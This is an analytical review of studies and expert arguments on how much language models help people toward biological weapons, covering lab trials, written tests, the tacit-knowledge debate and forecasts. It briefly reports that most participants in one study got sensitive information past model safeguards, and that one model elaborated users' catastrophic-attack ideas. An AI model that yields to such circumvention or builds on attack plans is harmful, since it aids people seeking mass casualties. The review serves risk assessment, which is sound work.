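*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that revises this account. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants who requested the right pieces also requested several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones.

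The researchers recalculated the success rate based on what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but a method that could not work. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41 percent, about twice the earlier figure. Of the 48 who failed, 31 were following a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out.

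Rodriguez and colleagues reported that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed part of this problem. In their trial, people with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to get them right.

The 41 percent is an upper limit, because some of the people who chose wrongly might have made a mistake in the lab even with a correct plan. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able, in which case the others would have done worse than 41 percent.

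If all 60 people had started with a correct plan and 41 percent had succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32 percent instead of 16. The internet-only group's rate was 18 percent, so the risk ratio for this task would have been about 1.75. Good advice on this one decision could have turned a slight disadvantage into a real gain, though not an enormous one even on these generous assumptions. A better model might also help people with lab work, or help the 17 who never requested anything.

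Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and no one has yet observed novices following the better advice in a laboratory.

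### Written questions

The gains were much larger on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity ("in silico" means on a computer). Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without.

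In the main result, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation.

The 4.16 figure, however, is an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound somewhat larger than it was. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold, from about 5 percent to about 17 percent.

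Trained biologists had answered four of the problem sets using the internet but no AI. Novices with AI, who had degrees in subjects such as English or philosophy, outscored them on three. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the biologists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Novices sometimes ignored good answers or failed to ask for them, which suggests they could have benefited more. But part of the gain the study measured may reflect the model's ability rather than the novices' own, because someone given a well-written question can paste it into a chatbot and copy out the reply.

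The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, and a handful found some of the questions online. Ten people produced most of the written answers, so their habits may have influenced the result. But the researchers gave both groups the most important published paper for one long virology task, which probably reduced AI's advantage. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

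### Why the laboratory gains are smaller

Zhang and colleagues and Active Site both used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The difference between their results therefore cannot be due to one study using newer models.

Some of the contrast comes from using ratios. AI raised accuracy on the written questions by about 12 percentage points, from 5% to 17%, and the success rate in growing cells by about 14 points, from 55% to 69%. The second gain is slightly larger in points, but its ratio is only 1.25 because so many people succeeded without AI. The internet is fairly useful for learning basic laboratory technique but helps little with difficult virology questions. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

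Ratios do not explain everything, because AI users did no better at assembling DNA, a task at which few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues suggest that test questions make things too easy for the models because experts write them, using the right terms and including the necessary facts. A novice in a laboratory has to turn a cloudy flask or a failed reaction into a question, and may not know which details matter. If the answer is wrong, the novice may not notice until days later.

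Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. But people who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more, were no more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

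The number of steps in laboratory work is a less convincing explanation than it may seem, because although one mistake can spoil everything, gains at separate steps multiply, as they do along the chain of an attack. If AI raised the chance of success at each of ten independent steps from 80 to 85 percent, the chance of completing all ten would rise from about 11 to about 20 percent. A long procedure can therefore magnify modest help. The help is lost only if the AI gives no benefit, or does damage, at a step that everyone has to pass, as seems to have happened with assembling DNA.

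In a piece for METR, Righetti leaves open whether trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory. They might understate it, because real users might have months to learn how to get good answers, and other developers might build tools that make the models easier to use. But Active Site's participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to arrange.

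### Trained biologists

Anthropic has run trials with people who know more than novices. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Nobody carried out the plans. Graders instead checked them for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

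| Group | Size | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a control group of six who had only the internet, but no one produced a complete plan. The best plan had two critical failures, the same as the best with Opus 4.6, and all but two of the Mythos Preview plans had at least four. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

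Groups of ten or twelve are too small for fine comparisons between models. The biologists with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical mistakes on average than those with the newer Opus 4.6. This may be due only to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 group having four days instead of three to use their 16 hours.

How much the drop to 4.3 matters depends on whether the person using the plan can correct its mistakes. A plan with four fatal mistakes still fails, so the improvement doesn't help someone who follows it blindly. But a biologist who can spot and correct four mistakes might not manage seven. Counting only successful plans would hide this progress until the number of mistakes reached zero. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would leave a large gap between writing it and carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts too.

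In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to devise plans for catastrophic attacks. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model elaborated on a user's idea without pointing out that it was unworkable.

These results give some reason to expect that trained people could gain more from AI than novices in practical work, because they can recognize a wrong answer and know what to ask next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) offers indirect evidence. Its authors' company, Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in laboratory research and asked them what to do next. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence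 hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist can supply such a hint, which a novice usually cannot. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so they may undervalue other sensible choices.

Anthropic reported a similar pattern when it tested the later Claude Mythos 5 on chemical weapons. It said the model was more capable when users had more scientific expertise and were better at drawing answers out of it. People without expertise also did significantly better with the model than a group with only the internet.

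In another exercise with the same model, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models to design a defense against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams scored higher than all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. With six teams, though, chance alone would put non-specialists in the top two places one time in five. No group worked without AI for comparison. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested that estimate.

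The two patterns can both be true. A biologist working outside her specialty has a lot to gain and enough training to use what she learns. A complete novice may gain more on a written test but still be further from a working result. In Active Site's trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but this is weak evidence because all the participants had so little experience.

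A direct test would give novices and trained biologists the same model and the same laboratory task. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, or any laboratory trial of AI's effect on trained biologists. Righetti calls for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. He admits these studies will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

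### Trials go out of date quickly

Active Site finished its experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, so the results are mainly about older models.

Speeding this up is difficult. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. He points out that this plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model.

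The Los Alamos researchers suggest saving time another way, by running a large trial, finding exactly where AI helps or misleads people, and turning those moments into tests for later models. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND does something close to this by checking whether 2026 models repeat the mistakes of 2025. Such a test can show that the advice has improved, but not whether a novice would understand it or carry it out correctly.

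As of early December 2026, no one seems to have repeated Active Site's trial with 2026 models, though Active Site has said it intends to repeat and refine the method. In an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to scale up its tests with human participants.

A repeat of the Active Site trial at the same size could easily be inconclusive again. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that AI doubled that rate, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Giving people more time could reduce that number by raising the success rate in both groups. But if the tasks are too easy, AI has little room to make a difference, as in the Los Alamos pilot, where most people without AI eventually finished.

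## Do the skeptics deny the risk or call it small?

Most skeptics call the risk small or say that it lies in the future. Their main argument is that making a biological weapon takes skills that people cannot learn from text. They seldom claim that this holds for every possible attacker and every kind of help AI can give, which would mean that AI adds almost no risk. They usually say that AI helps less than the headlines suggest, and that how much it helps depends on who is using it.

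### The argument from tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is deputy director of the biodefense graduate program at George Mason University. For an oral history project, she and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, along with the technicians and managers who worked with them. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to make biological weapons easy to build. She thinks they are now making the same mistake about AI. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

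1. Making a biological weapon takes several kinds of tacit knowledge, which individuals, teams and organizations hold.
2. Written instructions leave this knowledge out, whether a scientist or an AI model wrote them.
3. People without training cannot tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.
4. Designing an agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and each later stage takes different skills.

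She concludes that anyone who judges the threat by what AI can explain or design will exaggerate it.

The first premise covers more than manual skill. Individuals build up personal knowledge through years of practice, and may not know that they have it. A team develops communal knowledge, which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team splits up. An organization's habits and ways of dividing work can help people learn from each other or prevent it. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some of their tacit knowledge into words, but says that many analysts mistake this part for the whole.

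Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws much of her evidence from the Soviet bioweapons program. An institute in Russia designed a weapon that a plant in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that the plant received samples and about 400 pages of documentation, but that its staff tried for two years without success. The designers then came to work beside them, but it took three more years to adapt the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

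Trained scientists had trouble too. When the Soviet Union opened another facility in the 1970s, it recruited leading civilian virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. The American program started without such teachers, and its veterans told Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

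Secrecy makes learning harder still. To avoid detection, leaders of covert programs separate people who need to talk to each other, and they often value loyalty above competence. In South Africa's program, for example, a dentist once ran one of the facilities.

She also uses nuclear history to show that a good document may save little time. A spy gave Soviet physicists the American bomb design, and they dropped their own design to use it. By her account, they still had to repeat the calculations and laboratory work they had hoped to skip.

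One of her interviews suggests that even experts can misjudge the difficulty. She asked a Russian weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make a certain weapon, and he said of course, it was easy. Then she asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would need to know, and he finally admitted that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. An expert's quick answer about what AI makes possible may therefore be less reliable than one worked out stage by stage.

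### A strong and a weak version

The argument has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, nobody can make a biological weapon without tacit knowledge, and AI supplies none of it, so the risk AI adds by helping novices would be close to zero. In the weak version, a lack of tacit knowledge makes the work slow and likely to fail, and AI supplies some of what is missing, so the added risk would be small or would arrive later as AI improved.

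Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence supports the weak version much better than the strong one. The plant in Kazakhstan eventually produced a weapon, and the virologists learned weapons work. They needed time and teachers, so anything that reduced the time or partly replaced the teachers would have helped them.

A lot therefore depends on whether AI is more like the 400 pages or the visiting designers. Unlike a document, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph and suggest changes for local conditions. But it cannot work beside people and physically show them what they are doing wrong. When the interviewer asked about an AI assistant that could look at cells and say whether they were healthy, Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that any technology could capture that kind of judgment. She said she would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave more predictably.

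The premise that novices cannot spot bad advice fits Active Site's trial well, since many novices there followed plans that could not have worked. But this inability matters less as models make fewer mistakes. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that even perfect instructions would not give people laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust to local conditions. That is a fair point about how much good advice helps, but it does not rule out some benefit.

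Ouagrham-Gormley's point about later stages suggests that the overall chance of success is low. It does not by itself show that AI contributes little, since help at one stage raises the overall chance by the same proportion. She could answer that the stages are not independent. If people have to rework a design each time they move to a new stage or site, a better initial design may save them very little. She thinks this happened with the Soviet bomb. Her answer would be a good reason to expect a small effect from AI, but hardly a reason to expect none.

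The strong version has two further problems. A few of Active Site's novices managed the core tasks without a teacher or AI. Some potential attackers also have laboratory experience already, and if hands-on skill is what most people lack, information should be most useful to the few who have it.

Ouagrham-Gormley seems to agree that the starting point matters. She told Hear This Idea that people with no background would face a learning curve so steep that success might be impossible, while civilian biologists would start much further along and former weapons scientists would find it easier still. She also writes that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, but they would still have to test its suggestions in the lab.

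### Is the barrier a myth?

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think people should stop taking comfort in tacit knowledge. In the final version of their paper, which RAND published on the last day of 2025, they warn that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security". *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, explains their reasoning. Knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can easily put it into words. Brent and McKelvey break down the know-how a project requires into separate capabilities, and argue that language models may be able to describe each of them.

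Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for an attack in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned mostly from the internet, but he managed to obtain materials, choose between methods and deal with problems his sources had not prepared him for. They judge his work more complex than the laboratory work involved in handling animal viruses.

They also questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. In a June 2025 version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they argued that existing safety assessments underestimated the risk, and that it might already be too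 late for better tests to make much difference.

This claim is much stronger than their evidence can support. They checked whether the guidance was accurate but not whether anyone could follow it. Active Site's novices were guided by newer models and did no better on the core tasks.

The bomb-maker is also an imperfect comparison. Living organisms grow, mutate and die, unlike chemicals, and Ouagrham-Gormley thinks their unpredictability makes biological weapons especially hard to make. One success also does not show how many others failed. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes how Aum Shinrikyo made mistakes at several stages despite its wealth and its team of doctors, engineers and microbiologists. But Ouagrham-Gormley says the people on the cult's biological project had almost no relevant expertise, so that case does not prove much either.

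The bomb-maker did not use AI, so his case is better evidence about the total risk than about the risk AI adds. If a determined amateur can complete a hard technical project with the internet alone, the danger without AI is greater than skeptics believe, but AI may add less to it. Brent and McKelvey would also need to show that AI helps people who would otherwise have failed or given up. That is plausible, since most people are less persistent than the bomb-maker, but his case does not show it.

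Both sides have used the same virus to make their points. Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian postdoctoral researcher who went to learn how to prepare one essential ingredient at a New York laboratory where scientists had synthesized the virus. After about a year he could do it, but when he returned to Belgium he could not, perhaps because the water was different. Brent and McKelvey used the same virus, though not necessarily the same method, to show that a model can guide someone through the process. Both accounts may be correct, because a person can still fail at a procedure that a model has described accurately.

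SecureBio's essay on the "myth" of the barrier makes a narrower and more convincing claim. Jia and her colleagues need to show only that the simplest path to misuse takes little tacit knowledge, not that such knowledge is unimportant everywhere. If they are right, the Soviet cases are mainly evidence about more ambitious weapons. The essay, too, is more about how high the barrier is than about how far AI lowers it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, another SecureBio researcher, does address AI's role. He sees a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesized answer from a chatbot and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

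### Are novices the wrong people to study?

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, raised a different objection in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that companies have focused too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit for trials. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues divided potential attackers into five groups, from novices to highly capable organizations. They predicted that AI would help those in the middle most, because novices would probably fail even with it and the most capable groups could already do terrible things without it.

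The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pictured this as an S-shaped curve, with a person's expertise along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so a small gain in expertise makes the most difference to people in the middle.

The picture is helpful, but it does not show who matters most. Suppose AI moves everyone the same distance along such a curve. On one standard version, a person in the middle might go from a 50 percent chance of success to 73 percent, while a novice near the bottom goes from 0.25 percent to 0.67 percent. These numbers are invented and far too high for a real attack. The person in the middle gains 23 percentage points and the novice less than half a point, but the novice's chance nearly triples.

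Suppose the middle of the curve is the 150,000 people with doctorates in Righetti's estimate, and the bottom is the 20 million with bachelor's degrees. AI would add about 35,000 capable people in the first group and about 84,000 in the second, nearly all of whom would have no wish to hurt anyone. Moulange could therefore be right about which individuals gain most but wrong to pay less attention to novices. If the bottom of the curve is completely flat, however, AI would add no capable people among the novices, and the existing trials are too small to show whether it is flat.

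Moulange cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped create, as evidence that AI can overcome some of the tacit-knowledge barrier. Test-takers are shown an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and must explain what happened. Virologists correctly answered about 22 percent of questions in their own areas of expertise. Teams of experts scored about 40 percent, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 percent. Moulange says he still meets security experts who consider tacit knowledge an insurmountable barrier and have never heard of the test.

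The result is impressive, but it does not refute Ouagrham-Gormley. Moulange himself says the test cannot measure physical skills such as handling a pipette. Experts also framed the questions, a weakness the test shares with other written tests. The knowledge it tested was rare and practical, but somebody had put it into words and pictures. It was therefore no longer tacit by Brent and McKelvey's definition, and for Ouagrham-Gormley it would be only one of several kinds of knowledge.

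The two sides disagree partly about what counts as tacit knowledge. They need to find out how much of the necessary know-how a model can convey and how long people take to learn the rest. Revill and Jefferson treated the issue as a matter of degree before the current debate about chatbots, when they wrote that information and communications technology had contributed to a "partial erosion" of some aspects of tacit knowledge.

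Moulange admits that nobody has found definitive evidence that AI helps novices. He sees better evidence for people with doctorates, who gained little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's trials and noticeably more from later models. He notes that the samples were small. Ouagrham-Gormley could reply that the Soviet virologists were better trained than any of these people and still needed five years. But the virologists already had teachers and the support of a state. A smaller group with neither might gain more from AI, if AI can do some of the teaching.

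### What the skeptics concede

In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, said that "at this time" language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon", in a statement quoted by Peppin and colleagues. The commission was therefore judging the size of the added risk from the models of early 2024. It reasoned that the models provided no information beyond what was already on the internet. Götting argues that people can still benefit from finding and understanding existing information more easily, which weakens the commission's reasoning.

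Peppin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the end of 2024. They found that the language models and biological design tools of the time did not pose "an immediate risk", and that access to language models did not meaningfully increase the chance that someone could plan and carry out an attack. But they described harm from AI as a future risk, and wrote that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible".

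They also accepted that some people are better placed than others to carry out a biological attack. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, and judged that the danger from biological design tools was mostly limited to states and sophisticated users. This is a reason to think the risk is small, though it may be real among the people who have those skills and resources.

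The argument by Peppin and colleagues is weak in its evidence about language models. They relied largely on studies such as those by RAND and OpenAI, which were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. "No immediate risk" was a reasonable guess at the time, but the studies had not established it. Peppin and colleagues placed the burden of proof on the other side, quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But the claim that a very knowledgeable assistant would help somebody a little may not be extraordinary.

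An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, uses stronger language, calling the anticipated risk "hypothetical". It considers an increase in the use of biological weapons unlikely in the next few years, because attacks have been rare and mostly crude, and advances such as genetic engineering did not make them common. Yet it grants that AI might help someone looking for information, that such help would be most valuable to violent people who want these weapons, and that the rarity of attacks is no reason to ignore AI. The essay seems to call the risk hypothetical because the harm has not happened, without claiming that it is no more likely than before.

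Other skeptics expect the barrier to weaken. Olvera calls it real today but writes that none of the difficulties is permanent. She reports that even the most skeptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. She adds that automation would not remove every obstacle, since legitimate laboratories would refuse some of the work. Chan and colleagues make the related point that software can already let a model plan, use other tools and act on the results. An argument about what people can learn from text applies less well to a system that does part of the work itself.

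The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* takes a middle position. It says AI may lower the barriers at some stages more than at others, depending on who is using it and how much they can learn from it, but anyone who designs a biological agent must still test it in the real world.

Some skeptics suspect that incentives drive the alarm more than evidence does. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that advocacy and policy organizations have reasons to focus on the worst case, and that the public debate therefore presents the danger as more imminent than practitioners think it is. But skeptics have incentives too, since several of Peppin's co-authors worked for companies that build language models. And some of the people who reject the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier, including Jia and her colleagues, are laboratory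 practitioners.

Ouagrham-Gormley makes the clearest concession. "This is not to suggest that technologies such as AI are benign," she writes, and she asks that any regulation be based on studies of what scientists can really do with AI. In the Hear This Idea interview, she said she could not claim that nobody would ever use AI to produce a biological weapon. She complained that every debate about a new technology jumps from zero to 100, when people should ask whether it helps by nothing at all, half a percent or 10 percent. She did not say that the answer was zero, and she agreed that even 10 percent would be a lot.

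### How close does anyone come to saying zero?

None of these skeptics says that AI adds no risk. The statements that come closest to saying so are from AI developers describing their own models.

In 2024, OpenAI said that its o1 models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because the models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills. This is the strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument, and it would justify estimating that the models add almost no risk from novices. But OpenAI also said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and it raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the company had not assessed how useful the models were to novices. OpenAI therefore based its claim about novices on what laboratory work requires, without testing it.

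The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the model's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models that anyone can already download. The developer based this judgment on tests of the model's knowledge, performance as an agent and refusals, and on a trial with human participants.

The claim may well be true, but it concerns one model and can't be extended to AI as a whole, because small additions can accumulate. Suppose developers release ten downloadable models in turn, and each makes an attack 5 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. Every developer could reasonably call its own contribution immaterial, yet together they would have raised the chance of success by about 63 percent.

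### Three versions of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report described the same risk three times between January 2025 and February 2026, so it is useful for checking how the disagreement has changed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report, and a panel with representatives from 30 countries comments on the drafts.

In January 2025, the writers saw growing evidence that AI was "lowering some barriers" to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. They said the real-world impact remained unclear because governments keep much of the evidence secret and the law often prohibits the relevant tests. They were also unsure how much the models' instructions would help novices in practice.

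In an October update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons, and called the evidence "limited and contested". They reported a significant debate over whether current systems would "substantially" assist realistic attackers. Their wording was not entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the update they wrote that AI was already "uplifting" biological threats.

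In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified the uncertainty as "how much AI systems increase the overall level" of biological and chemical risk. It treated as established that models could provide detailed information and matched or exceeded experts on many relevant tests. It described the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed, and noted that some experts still saw equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices. According to the report, it was unclear whether existing evaluations overestimated or underestimated the risk.

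Throughout this period, the writers were more confident about what the models could do than about what attackers could do with them. The phrase "how much" suggests that they assumed some increase in risk, but two words are weak evidence. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the October update carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any particular contributor. The documents are good evidence of how a large group of experts described the open questions, but they do not show that every expert accepts that AI raises the risk at all.

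The table below sorts the positions by the level at which each places AI's effect, and by what each implies about whether that effect exists, how large it is and when it would occur.

| Who | Level of effect | Existence | Magnitude | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouagrham-Gormley | Chance that an attack succeeds | Not denied | Small for novices; some help for experts | No date; skills take years to build |
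| US biotechnology commission | Chance that someone makes a weapon | Not denied | Not significant | As of January 2024 |
| Peppin and colleagues | Chance that an attack succeeds | Accepted as a possibility | Not meaningful for the models of 2024 | A future risk |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Use of biological weapons | "Hypothetical", but not dismissed | Some help with information | No increase in use likely in the next few years |
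| Olvera | Chance that an attack succeeds | Accepted | Limited today | Grows as laboratories become automated |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Capability that one model adds | Not addressed for AI as a whole | Immaterial compared with downloadable models | As of November 2026 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Task performance and overall risk | Apparently assumed | Uncertain | Models already give relevant help; effect on attacks unclear |
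| Moulange | Task performance and chance that an attack succeeds | Accepted | Largest for people with some expertise; unproven for novices | Already present, and likely to grow within a few years |
| Brent and McKelvey | Chance that an attack succeeds | Asserted | Larger than existing assessments suggest | Already present with the models of 2024 |

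## How far apart are experts when they give probabilities and dates?

Experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic differ by a factor of hundreds. They differ much less on how much a more capable AI would multiply that chance, with typical answers ranging from about two to seven across studies. Their predicted dates have been both too late and too early. AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult written test more than five years earlier than the median respondent expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory less than forecasters predicted.

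### Five times the risk, if AI passed a test

The most direct figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 summary of its survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. Everyone estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what language models might be able to do by early 2026.

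The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other scenarios raised it by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

A median doesn't show how many experts expected no increase in risk, which would be the most direct measure of how many reject the claim that AI raises it. Suppose five experts start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2 and 3 percent, and only the middle one changes her answer, from 0.3 to 1.5. The median rises fivefold, although four of the five see no added risk. Such a pattern is unlikely among 46 people, especially since a separate group of superforecasters gave similar answers. But the medians are still consistent with a sizeable minority expecting no change.

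The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent also does not measure what passing the test would cause. An expert who imagines AI passing a hard virology test by early 2026 is imagining AI that has advanced faster than she expected. She may raise her estimate because of everything else such an AI could do.

Her first answer already includes some chance that AI will pass. If she gives 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passes, she cannot consistently think a pass is more than 20 percent likely, because a 20 percent chance of a 1.5 percent risk already accounts for the whole 0.3 percent. If she thinks a pass is 5 percent likely, her estimate if AI does not pass must be about 0.24 percent, and her estimate if it does is more than six times as high.

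In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The experts' median estimate was 1.25 percent, and it fell to 0.4 percent when they assumed two kinds of safeguards. First, companies would have to prevent people from downloading the most advanced models and from getting around the models' refusals. Second, major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

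On these figures, the safeguards remove nearly 90 percent of the risk that AI had added. But DNA screening would also stop some people who never used AI, so part of the drop may come from the original 0.3 percent risk. The experts could have expected AI to add more than 0.1 percentage points even with safeguards, if they also expected screening to lower the risk from other sources.

### The test that AI passed early

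Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the listed AI abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

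This is the test about failed virology experiments that Moulange cited as evidence against the tacit-knowledge barrier. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to look up. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties.

In early 2024, the US biotechnology commission reasoned that language models offered nothing beyond what was on the internet. That reasoning is hard to apply to a model that outperforms virologists with internet access, on questions designed so that searching won't help.

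Ho and Berg point out that the test is more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment probably adds little risk, but one that can may or may not be useful to an attacker. They still consider this test much better evidence than the other two common public tests. One draws on published information about biology in general, and the other often resembles a science quiz.

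Hong and colleagues tested novices who could use o3, the model that had matched a top team of virologists, and detected no advantage on the core laboratory tasks.

High scores are no longer limited to closed models. The *Beam* model, which anyone can download, scored 52 percent on the questions that need no pictures, compared with 21.1 percent for experts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Its developer, Reflection, cautions that the test measures knowledge, not "end-to-end biological misuse capability". The safeguards scenario assumed that non-experts could make influenza, and Beam's score does not show that they now can. The score does make one of the scenario's safeguards less realistic, because a law that keeps future models closed would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

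### When forecasters could check their answers

Nobody can check forecasts for 2028 yet, but the Active Site trial made it possible to check forecasts on a related question. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the trial's results were available, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

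The median forecast was 12 percent for people with only the internet and 27 percent for people who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and biosecurity experts were in between.

These groups are small, and none of the differences the researchers tested between them was statistically significant. When the researchers drew repeated random samples from the forecasts, the ranking stayed the same in more than 75 percent of them. This suggests that superforecasters probably had an edge, but a second trial could easily change the order.

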